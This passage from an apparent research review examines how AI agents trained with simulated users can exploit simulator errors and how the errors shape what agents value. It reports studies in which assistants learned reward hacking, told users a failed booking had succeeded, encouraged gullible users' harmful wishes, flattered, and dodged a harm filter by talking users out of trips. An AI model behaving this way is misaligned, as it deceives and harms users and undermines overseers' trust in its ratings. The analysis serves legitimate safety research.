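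A third agent also received coaching. After each conversation, a coaching model read MIMESIS's private thought and next message and wrote a short note on how the agent could have served the user better. Training then compared how probable each piece of the agent's reply was with the note and without it:

$$\Delta=\log\pi(\text{word}\mid\text{conversation, note})-\log\pi(\text{word}\mid\text{conversation}).$$

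The training gives each word a weight of $1/(1+e^{-5\Delta})$. A word that becomes twice as probable given the note gets a weight of 0.97, and one that becomes half as probable gets 0.03, so the training mostly reinforces the parts of the agent's reply that the note makes more probable. Coaching raised the average score to 31.1.

These averages combine very different results across environments. Averaged over the nine users, replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS raised the score in FunctionGym from about 6 to 21. In the customer-service environment, the closest to the tasks that motivated the work, the score rose only from 14.1 to 15.6, and with coaching it fell back to 14.3. The results were more encouraging in IntentionGym, which was not part of the training. Practice with MIMESIS raised the agent's score there from 175 to 193, while practice with GPT-5.5 lowered it slightly, to 165.

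Every user in these agent tests was simulated, and at least one of the nine, OSim, was not entirely new in kind because it learned from largely the same conversations as MIMESIS. The gains with Claude, Gemini and Kimi models make it unlikely that the agent had merely learned MIMESIS's quirks. But training with Suh and colleagues' plain role-played user also produced gains with unfamiliar simulators that did not appear with real people, so we don't yet know whether training with MIMESIS benefits real users.

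### Practising with users whose messages arrive incomplete

If real users leave out information, training an assistant with simulated users who do the same should help. Bao and colleagues tested this without changing anything else about the user. The simulated user writes a full reply, and a program then gives each sentence a fixed probability of being replaced by the marker "inaudible". The user doesn't know what the agent missed, so the setup resembles a bad phone line more than a person withholding information.

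The agents had 2 or 4 billion parameters and worked on shop tasks from τ²-bench and restaurant, hotel and train bookings from ToolWOZ. The table shows the larger agent's success rates with complete messages and with 40% of sentences at risk.

| What the agent practised with | Shop: complete | Shop: incomplete | Bookings: complete | Bookings: incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
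| Complete messages | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Incomplete messages | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Incomplete messages lowered every agent's performance, and training on them didn't reliably help. Mixing complete and incomplete messages, or gradually removing more information, also produced no gain larger than the variation between training runs.

Telling the agent to ask more questions didn't work either, because it didn't know which missing details mattered. A prompt warning it that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap, but hardly changed its success. Bao and colleagues then returned to 150 places in conversations where an important detail seemed to have been lost, and tried different continuations. Restoring the lost message raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat it, made at the right moment, recovered 41% of that gain, or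 25% in the cases that survived a closer check. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%.

Bao and colleagues got better results by changing how training assigns credit. Ordinary training gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so a useful question and a pointless repeat search count equally if they occur in the same conversation. In their method, STAGPO, the agent writes a private note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is filling the gap. A program uses the notes to find turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, such as knowing the area and party size for a restaurant booking but not the time. A turn then receives the credit

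$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\frac{G_{i,t}-\bar G}{\sigma},$$

where $A_i$ is the usual credit for the whole attempt, $G_{i,t}$ is the attempt's final reward, discounted for the turns it still took, $\bar G$ is the average for turns in that situation, and $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards for the task. The agent that asks for the time and completes the booking gets more credit for that turn than one that searches again and fails.

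With incomplete booking messages, the larger agent trained this way succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% after ordinary training. It reached 80.8% even after practising only with complete messages. The smaller agent gained more from practising with incomplete messages (76.8% compared with 72.9%). On the shop tasks, the larger agent's advantage was small. So an agent may fail to benefit from a more difficult simulated user because the training doesn't identify which of its actions helped. In that case, a more realistic user won't fix the problem.

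This doesn't contradict Suh and colleagues. Their fine-tuned simulator changed what users asked for and how they reacted, whereas Bao and colleagues only removed information from otherwise cooperative replies. Bao and colleagues' marker also makes the agent's job easier by showing exactly where something is missing. When a real customer forgets to mention that she wants to hear both refund amounts, her message looks complete.

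## Do agents learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes?

Agents can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, at least judging by tests of trained agents with another simulator. There is less evidence from tests with people, because apparently nobody has tested the same agent with people at several points during its training.

One risk of training with an inaccurate simulated user is that the agent fails to generalise, so its score with the simulator rises while its performance with people rises less or not at all. Suh and colleagues saw this when they trained an assistant with a plain role-played user. The assistant gained 20 points with that simulator, but people did not like it measurably more or less than the untrained model.

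*Simulator exploitation* is a worse problem, in which the agent raises its score through behaviour that works only because the simulated user is wrong. Its performance with real people can fall while its score keeps rising. The agent doesn't have to intend this, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour earned more reward, whether that behaviour served the user well or benefited from the simulated user's mistake.

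### Why training finds the errors

The simulated score of a policy $\pi$ is its real performance plus an error:

$$J(\pi;\,\text{simulator})=J(\pi;\,\text{people})+e(\pi).$$

Training looks for the highest total, so it favours policies that are good and also policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose that real performance and the error vary from policy to policy along independent bell curves, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. If a policy scores $d$ points above average with the simulator, its expected advantage with people is

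$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,d.$$

With equal variances, a policy that looks 20 points better than average is actually about 10 points better, which is still an improvement. The best-looking of a thousand policies will usually have a larger $d$ than the best-looking of ten, and so a larger error. Random errors like these make the score too optimistic without making the agent worse. The agent gets worse only if the behaviour that triggers the error also harms the people the agent serves.

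In an invented example, policy A finds out what the customer wants and solves the problem. It succeeds 72% of the time with the simulator and 70% with people. Policy B presses the customer to confirm early. The simulated customer responds by listing everything in her instructions, so B succeeds with her 90% of the time. Real customers agree to things they haven't understood, and B succeeds with only 40% of them.

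Training selects B, and it can do so without comparing two finished policies. In a few attempts, the agent happens to ask for confirmation early. Those attempts score higher, so the algorithm makes early requests slightly more likely, and this repeats thousands of times. A developer who had checked the simulator with an agent like A would have found an error of only two points.

Now suppose the agent trains with four simulators in equal shares. Some have the flaw, and the others respond as people do.

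| Simulators with the flaw | A's average | B's average | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 70.5% | 52.5% | A |
| 2 of 4 | 71.0% | 65.0% | A |
| 3 of 4 | 71.5% | 77.5% | B |
| 4 of 4 | 72.0% | 90.0% | B |

If all four share the flaw, using four is no better than using one. Testing the agent with a fifth simulator that has the same flaw won't help either, because B will again be 18 points ahead.

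Even when only one simulator is flawed, an agent might learn to recognise it from its writing and press only that one. This third policy would average 75% in training, better than A. With real people it would do as well as A, unless some of them wrote like the flawed simulator.

### Higher reward, lower competence

The clearest recent case comes from Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), whose *LOGIGEN* method generates practice tasks for agents that use databases. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on some of these tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user both times. The only difference was the simulator's *temperature*, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words. It was 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. A word with probability $p$ at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$ at temperature $T$, so two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%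 at temperature 1 have about 98% and 2% at temperature 0.1. The simulated user at 0.1 was therefore very predictable.

The agent with the predictable user earned more reward, and sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested saved versions of both agents on τ²-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. With DeepSeek, the first agent's scores stayed high throughout. With GPT-4.1, its score on the shop tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, with no sign of a problem in its training reward. The other agent, trained at temperature 1.0, earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

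The reward in *LOGIGEN* comes from comparing the database with the correct final state, so the agent couldn't have gained by pleasing a judge. Any advantage it found must have come through what the simulated user said. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. That is plausible, but the scores would look much the same if the agent had only come to depend on DeepSeek's usual wording. The experiment shows that the agent was less competent with one unfamiliar simulator, GPT-4.1. This makes a similar loss with real people likely, but the agent wasn't tested with them.

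The result also affects how to read the main claim in *LOGIGEN*, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and that test, while several of the rival agents faced GPT-4.1. The main agent did train at the safer temperature of 1.0, but scores with the training simulator were the only kind that did not fall in the experiment.

### An exploit from 2005

Dialogue researchers found a similar problem twenty years earlier, and they could see what the agent was doing. Schatzmann and colleagues trained three simulated callers on 697 recorded conversations with flight-booking systems. The simplest caller, the 1997 design, looked up its reply using only the system's last move. A learning agent practised with each caller for 100,000 rounds. It had to obtain and confirm four details: the two cities, the date and the time. The test score added 25 points for each detail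 obtained and another 25 for each one confirmed, and subtracted one point for every system turn.

The agent trained with the simplest simulated caller scored 129.9 with that caller, but 62.9 with a more sophisticated one. The best hand-built system had scored 108.2 in the recordings with real people.

In many situations this agent only repeated a detail in passing ("so you're flying to London") and waited. The simplest caller usually answered, because people in the recordings had often spoken after a turn that included such a remark, and it could not learn that the remark alone doesn't call for an answer. The better callers mostly stayed silent, as a person might, and the agent lost points turn after turn.

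All three agents also opened by asking for all four details at once, whereas the hand-built systems asked for only 24% to 43% of the missing details at a time. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to answer such a long request badly and sometimes hang up, but none of the three simulated callers had this limitation. Testing each agent with the other two callers therefore exposed the waiting habit but could not expose the problem with asking for everything at once. This problem is an example of the bottom row of the table above.

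However, a drop in score with a different simulated user does not always mean that the agent had exploited the first one's mistakes. Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, trained agents with a cooperative or an uncooperative simulated caller, and with few or many speech-recognition errors. The agent trained in the easiest conditions averaged 73.7 points there but only 10.0 with the uncooperative caller and many errors. The agent trained in those hard conditions averaged 10.2 in them, so the first agent's score dropped because the test was harder. To detect exploitation, a developer needs to know what an agent without the suspect training would have scored in the same test.

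### How much reward do the mistakes offer?

An agent can learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes only if they increase its reward. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in conversations where an agent had succeeded. Across the existing simulators they compared, the simulated user had broken its instructions in 48.1% to 60.6% of the successes. Typical violations are revealing a constraint too early and making up a detail. The agent had not trained with these simulators, so the figures indicate the opportunity for exploitation rather than its extent.

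The number of successes that include a simulator mistake probably overstates how much agents can gain by exploiting those mistakes. Early disclosure, the most common mistake Jain and Sandhu found, lowered the agent's pass rate by only 0.04. Many successes that include it would therefore have happened anyway, and training gives the agent little incentive to seek it out. The pass rate fell by 0.52 when the simulated user departed from its goal, so training would push the agent to prevent that mistake if it could.

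Zheng and colleagues try to make the simulator follow its instructions by reviving the agenda of the 2007 simulators, a stack that a language model now updates before it writes each message. This cut the share of successes that involved a violation to 33.6%. With their largest model as the user, the success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% on the shop tasks and fell from 47.2% to 42.4% on the airline tasks. Because a more faithful simulator can raise or lower the success rate, developers can't use that rate to tell whether they have fixed the simulator. Nobody has yet trained an agent with this simulator and then tested the agent with people.

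### Varying the simulated user

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to add variety, and in Zeng and colleagues' experiment it was enough to prevent the fall. But it only makes one model's replies less predictable. If that model gives in to pressure at every temperature, the agent can still exploit that weakness. Zeng and colleagues also recommend using several different models as users, varying the users' personalities and including users who make mistakes.

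Using several models helps less if they are wrong in the same way. The gap of about 20 points that Phan and colleagues found appeared with commercial models from three companies. An agent trained with several simulators as cooperative as those in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* would still learn to expect patient and forthcoming customers.

The kind of variety matters too. In Lemon and Liu's experiment, an agent that practised with a cooperative caller and many recognition errors did at least as well in all four test conditions as one that practised with few errors. Practice with the uncooperative caller, which chose its moves at random, was less useful. When tested with a cooperative caller, agents trained with the uncooperative one scored lower than those trained with a cooperative one, by about 19 to 20 points if there were few recognition errors and about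 24 to 29 points if there were many. Bao and colleagues found that removing parts of the user's messages could also do harm. At several stages of training on the shop tasks, agents trained on incomplete messages were compared with agents trained on complete ones. They did worse in 22 of 24 comparisons, and by 7.2 points on average across all 24.

Tests with people support the use of varied practice partners more strongly than they support the other defences. In *Overcooked*, people did better with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with one that had practised with a single clone. For customer service, the only such evidence is the small Persona Policies test. Neither study checked whether the less successful agent had exploited its practice partner, so the benefit may simply have come from broader experience.

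### Testing with a simulator kept out of training

A developer can save the agent at intervals, test each version with a simulator not used in training, and stop training when those scores begin to fall. For Zeng and colleagues' agent, tests with GPT-4.1 would have given a developer reason to stop at around step 700, when tests with DeepSeek still looked fine.

The developer then needs another simulator, or people, to measure how good the chosen version is, because picking the version that scores highest with GPT-4.1 favours versions that GPT-4.1 happens to overrate. The bias is small with only ten versions to choose from, but it grows if the developer repeats the process with many training runs.

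Choosing the test simulator is difficult. The three commercial models in Phan and colleagues' comparison would be poor checks on one another. Simulators trained to imitate users came closer to the human success rate than the commercial models did, with success rates within 10.3 points of it. But that result is for one fixed agent, and a simulator that is accurate about an ordinary agent can be wrong about one that presses customers. Average reward doesn't help with the choice either. In Jain and Sandhu's telephone-support tasks, the agent earned the same average reward, 0.947, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as users, although their fidelity scores were 0.474 and 0.737.

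Schatzmann and colleagues tried using recorded conversations instead of a second simulator. They measured how closely each conversation followed the learned strategy and checked whether the closer ones had gone better. The correlation was 0.28 for the agent trained with the most sophisticated simulated caller and 0.16 for the one trained with the simplest. This method ranks the agents sensibly without relying on a simulated user, but it can't show how callers would respond if asked for four details at once, because none of the recorded systems did that.

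No one appears to have tested with people whether stopping early in this way preserves an agent's competence. The nearest evidence comes from Suh and colleagues, who found that unfamiliar simulators ranked the study's assistants in the same order as people did but greatly exaggerated the weakest assistant's improvement.

### Revising the simulator as the agent changes

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that people play with the current agent from time to time and that the clone be retrained on the results. In the worked example, a few hundred conversations between policy B and real customers would show that people agree to things they don't want. A simulator retrained on these conversations would give B a score near 40%, and training would return to A. The developer would have to repeat this process because the next version of the agent might exploit a different flaw. Each round exposes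 people to an agent that may serve them badly.

There is good evidence that this kind of updating works when applied to a judge. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes training a simulated user with a reward from a classifier meant to tell simulated users from real ones. When the classifier was fixed, the simulator learned to exploit it within 75 training steps. It earned more reward, while its conversations became less natural and easier to identify as simulated. Retraining the classifier regularly during training prevented this.

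That remedy depended on a large collection of real conversations, which stays useful however the simulator changes. A developer updating a simulated user has no such collection, because nobody has recorded how people respond to the agent's newest behavior. The simulator in that study also trained with only one assistant model, so it may still react unrealistically to an agent that behaves differently.

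*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the revision without collecting any human data. A coding agent, Claude Code, reads the conversations and statistics during training. When it finds a problem, such as a simulated user leaking an answer, it can edit the simulated user's instructions, the rewards or the training settings. It can also replace some of the simulated user's replies with ones produced by explicit rules. On ColBench, where an agent has to draw hidden requirements out of a user, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method.

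GPT-4o-mini, which was not the default training simulator, played the user in that test, so the agent had probably not just learned one simulator's quirks. But we can learn little from the improvement about simulated users in particular. When Cai and colleagues changed only the user, by having rules produce half of the replies, success went from 20.0% to 21.3%, well within the variation between evaluations. The coding agent's task was to make practice more informative, and without human data it could not detect that a simulated user was more patient than real ones. Cai and colleagues warn against treating such results as evidence of reliable behaviour with real users.

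### Training the simulator for its worst case

The remaining approach changes what the simulator learns in the first place. Developers usually train a simulator to be accurate on average across their recordings. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong aim, since an agent in training will seek out the rare situations where the simulator is wrong. They propose choosing the simulator $\hat M$ that solves

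$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big|.$$

Here $M$ is the real environment and $V_\pi$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects. The inner part finds the policy for which the simulator's error is largest, and the outer part picks the simulator that keeps that error smallest.

In the worked example, the two aims can favor different simulators. The flawed simulator overrates A by 2 points and B by 50. Suppose another simulator overrates both by 10. If 95% of the recordings come from agents like A and 5% from agents like B, the flawed simulator has an average error of 4.4 points and the other has 10, so ordinary training would select the flawed one. The minimax rule would select the other, because its worst error is 10 points rather than 50. An agent trained with that simulator would see 80% for A and 50% for B, and would correctly settle on A.

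Finding the worst policy sounds impossible when there are endlessly many, but Dann and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. This gives a procedure that a developer can repeat:

1. Train a critic to detect where simulated outcomes differ from real ones.
2. Train a second agent whose reward at each step is the error the critic finds, so that it learns to steer into the simulator's weak spots.
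3. Collect real data in those situations and retrain the simulator on it.

The guarantees depend on demanding assumptions. The main analysis assumes the reward is known, which is suitable when the reward comes from a database check but not when it depends on a simulated user's satisfaction. The paper also covers learning the reward together with the environment. The simulator must be flexible enough to fit the real environment well, and training must find a fit close to the best available. The data must also cover the situations that policies can reach. The paper's bound includes a *coverage constant*, which grows when this coverage is poor.

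Dann and colleagues tested the method on control tasks with continuous movement. It reduced the simulator's prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained entirely in simulation then performed almost as well as the best possible in the real environment. They did not test it with simulated people. Another approach is to keep the agent away from unfamiliar situations. piKL does this by penalising departures from human play, and it has done well with people in *Hanabi* and *Diplomacy*.

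The third step of the minimax method would be hard to apply to customers. A developer can send a robot into any corner of a room to measure the friction there, but learning how customers respond to an agent that pressures them requires exposing real people to such an agent. The developer could use paid participants with imaginary orders, but with nothing at stake they may not react to pressure as a customer would.

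## Can the simulator's errors become part of what the agent values?

Policy B, from the worked example above, presses customers to confirm early. If it does badly with real customers, it may lack skill because it never learned to find out what people want. But it may also have come to pursue early confirmation for its own sake. It would then keep pressing a customer who has asked for time to think, even though it could easily wait.

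"Values" is shorthand here for this second pattern of behaviour. A developer can test for it by checking whether three things are true at once:

1. The agent is able to do what the person wants.
2. It has enough information to work out what that is.
3. It still does what pleased the simulator.

An agent that can't do what the person wants needs more practice, and one that lacks the information needs to ask better questions. Neither remedy helps an agent that meets all three conditions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case from a video game, in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin but instead learned to run to the right, which it did competently.

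The agent might pursue a specific goal, such as early confirmation, or a more general one, such as the approval of whoever is judging it. If a customer hates pressure, an agent that pursues early confirmation presses her anyway. An agent that pursues approval stops once it notices her dislike, but it may flatter or mislead her if that gets a better rating.

A simulator's error could become part of the agent's values in three ways: the simulated person may give the reward, the agent may infer people's goals with a wrong model of how they behave, or the simulator may misrepresent some people or leave them out.

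### When the simulated person gives the reward

The best-known experiment is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). It started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model that already had safety training. In each round, the assistant talked with simulated users, who rated its replies, and was then trained with those ratings as its reward before the next round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the advice setting.

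| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user's good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
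| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users open to manipulation. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement, while the other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, but behaved properly with everyone else.

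This result is alarming, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the claim. The assistant gave the other 98% of users the different responses they wanted, so it had not acquired a general taste for encouraging drug use. It had learned to give each user whatever that user would rate highly, which looks more like pursuing approval. Harmful behaviour learned in one setting also often appeared in others, so the assistant had probably learned something broader than four separate behaviours.

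The gullible users may not have been an error in the simulator, either. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a small minority of real people would give the same ratings as these simulated users. If so, training on real users' ratings could teach the same behaviour, and a more accurate simulator would not prevent it. They did not test this with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

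One of the two safeguards tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It improved the assistant's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests were poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained assistant scored the same on them as the original.

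The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out training conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped. In the booking setting, though, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned to avoid bad ratings in a way that was harder to detect. It talked users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

### Later experiments with simulated audiences

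The models in that experiment are now old, but *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern with somewhat newer ones. El and Zou had two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages, and training reinforced the majority's choice. El and Zou used two training methods and checked the results for five kinds of harmful content, such as misrepresentation and disinformation. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The two exceptions were both for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased after training.

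Some of the relative increases are small in absolute terms. The best-known sales figure, a 14% rise in misrepresentation, was an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or from about 23 to about 27 of the 1,024 products tested. The change in Qwen's social media posts was more serious, with disinformation rising from 1.7% to 4.8% under one of the methods.

El and Zou also tested one trained model with people. Simulated customers preferred its sales pitches to the untrained model's in 55.9% of comparisons, and real people preferred them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulated customers were therefore a good guide to which pitches people would prefer. Misrepresentation was too rare to explain much of that preference, so the model had mostly learned to write pitches that people like, though it also made slightly more false claims.

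One possible remedy is to delay the rating. In *RLHS* (2025), a language model plays a customer who consults a chatbot, makes a decision and then rates the service. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. Such a claim can earn a good rating until the customer discovers the truth. The proposed method therefore shows the simulated customer some of the consequences of the decision before asking for a rating. This corrects the reward even if the simulated customer is gullible during the conversation.

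### Simulated annotators

Companies also pay human annotators to compare pairs of replies, and train assistants on their choices. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues replaced these annotators with 13 simulated ones, made by giving different prompts to several language models. The researchers also reversed 25% of the choices used in training to imitate human inconsistency. Without these reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

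The simulated humans were very good at ranking training methods. The order of 11 systems in simulation almost matched the order based on human feedback, with a correlation of 0.98. They were much less useful for training a model that people would like. The table shows how often people preferred each model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Source of the feedback used in training | Win rate with people |
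|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with added noise | 43% |
| One GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The single GPT-4 annotator was far more consistent than people are, yet training on its feedback gave better results. Dubois and colleagues think that disagreement among annotators makes the reward less accurate, so a model that trains on it for long enough begins to exploit the errors. The 13 simulated annotators reproduced this problem, as intended, so that Dubois and colleagues could test training methods under realistic conditions. A developer who wants to train the best assistant may not want to reproduce it.

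*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with the specific individuals they stood in for. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four assistants, and GPT-4o then played each person using a profile they had provided. Overall, the simulated people ranked the assistants in the same order as the real people did. But a simulated person chose the real person's favourite assistant only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. People's own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated people also ranked the assistant listed first at the top in 45% of cases, and the one listed last in 7%. Shuffling the order removes this bias from an average, but individual choices remain very noisy.

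Using real annotators doesn't remove the risk of teaching assistants to flatter. Two of the four assistants had trained on ratings from real people, and they flattered users more and were more eager to form relationships with them than the other two. Real people gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits, and the simulated people rewarded flattery about as much. Kirk and colleagues worry that what people reward in a short test may not be good for them over months of use.

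Human ratings are also an imperfect standard for judging simulated ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the apparent error in a simulated annotator may therefore come from the human data.

Simulated judges can also miss things that people care about. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how assistants respond to users' emotions, two simulators' rankings correlated with people's at 0.82 and 0.70. People seemed to give more weight than the simulators did to how the assistant presented itself, such as whether it spoke like an outside helper. An assistant trained with these simulators would have little reason to get this right, though it might still be willing to if a user asked.

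### When a habit looks like a preference

An agent can also learn a wrong goal without any simulated person rating its behavior. Many proposed assistants infer what people want from what they do, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. This requires a model of how people turn their wishes into actions.

In an invented example, an online shop preselects express delivery, and Mei Davis keeps that setting in 90 of 100 orders. The assistant assumes that she usually chooses what she likes best, with some random mistakes. A common way to write this is

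$$P(\text{express})=\frac{e^{u}}{1+e^{u}},$$

where $u$ is how much more she likes express than standard delivery. A 90% rate gives $u=\ln 9\approx 2.2$, a strong preference for express.

In fact, she rarely looks at the delivery box. If she overlooks it in a share $h$ of her orders and chooses express in a share $q$ of the others, then

$$0.9=h+(1-h)\,q.$$

The preference the assistant infers depends entirely on the value of $h$ it assumes.

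| Orders in which she overlooks the box | Express when she looks | Inferred $u$ | What she seems to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | +2.2 | Express |
| 50% | 80% | +1.4 | Express |
| 80% | 50% | 0 | Either |
| 87.5% | 20% | −1.4 | Standard |

All four rows fit her orders equally well. If the last row is true, an assistant that assumes the first will pay for express delivery every time, even though it can choose standard. Another thousand orders will only make it more confident in its mistaken assumption.

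*Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar problem in simulation. A short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a better one. An observer who assumes the person is roughly rational concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. Using the wrong model of the person harmed the inference much more than the irrationality did. The irrationality sometimes improved the inference when the observer's model accounted for it.

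### Can observation alone reveal what people want?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't, even when the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into a policy $\pi$:

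$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The observer knows $\pi$ and has to find $R$. But for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour. Mei Davis's orders fit at least three extreme explanations:

- She wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed routine.
- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational and always does the opposite of what she wants.

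Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't help, because each of these explanations requires little more than a description of her behaviour. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account is probably more complex, because it would also have to describe her particular biases. They do show that any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which both the wants and the planner are reversed.

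The theorem does not rule out inference that starts from assumptions about people, such as that they seldom do the opposite of what they want. People make such assumptions about one another all the time. But without them, an agent could not learn which actions were mistakes, even from a clone that predicted every action perfectly.

### How wrong can the model of people be?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems, one discouraging and one encouraging, about how much a small error in a developer's assumptions affects the result.

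The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model of people, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose goals the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. To construct this person, Hong and colleagues made the behaviour differ from the model only at the exact actions in the recording. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

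The encouraging theorem puts a limit on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers describing the person's true goals, and $\tilde\theta$ is the observer's estimate of them. $\pi^*$ is the person's actual behaviour, and $\tilde\pi$ is the behaviour the model predicts for someone with those goals. As the gap between $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi^*$ narrows, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion.

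The theorem has two main conditions. The data must be enough to identify the goals if the model is correct, and the probability of each action must be *strongly log-concave* in the goals, meaning its logarithm curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by $c$. Roughly, an option that becomes less attractive as the goals change can't become attractive again as they change further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

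The theorem offers little assurance about errors caused by a strong habit, such as Mei Davis's. Her choices also violate its condition, because habit keeps her rate of choosing express delivery above 87.5% however much she dislikes it. The logarithm of that rate therefore curves upwards at low values of $u$. Even if the limit did apply, it would allow a large error, because the assistant's model predicts that someone with her true preference would choose express in 20% of orders, but she chooses it in 90%.

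Hong and colleagues also tested their result with a game in which the player lands a spacecraft and the observer must infer where the landing pad is. They recorded ten people and trained a clone on their play. As they moved the observer's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the clone, the observer's estimate of the location steadily improved. This supports the encouraging theorem, but the test used the clone in place of real people, and the location of a landing pad is much simpler than what a customer wants.

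### An assistant that expects to be corrected

An assistant can reduce this risk by remaining unsure about the person's goal while it works. In an *assistance game*, the assistant and the person share one reward, but only the person knows the goal $\theta$ on which it depends. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,\,a_t^{\text{person}},\,a_t^{\text{assistant}};\,\theta)\Big],$$

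where $s_t$ is the situation, the two $a_t$ terms are the players' actions, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The assistant gains nothing by merely appearing helpful, since the reward depends on the real goal.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied this to building houses in the video game *Minecraft*. Only the person sees the blueprint. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns one point, and each wrong change loses one.

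The assistant needs a model of people to practise with, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people and compared eight models. Models trained only to earn points built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Clones predicted the actions well but built too slowly, with the best finishing about 41% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Using piKL, the method from the *Hanabi* experiments, to add planning to a clone raised its share to 75%, and assistants trained with the resulting model were generally the best.

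Real people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed fewer building actions with its help than alone. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

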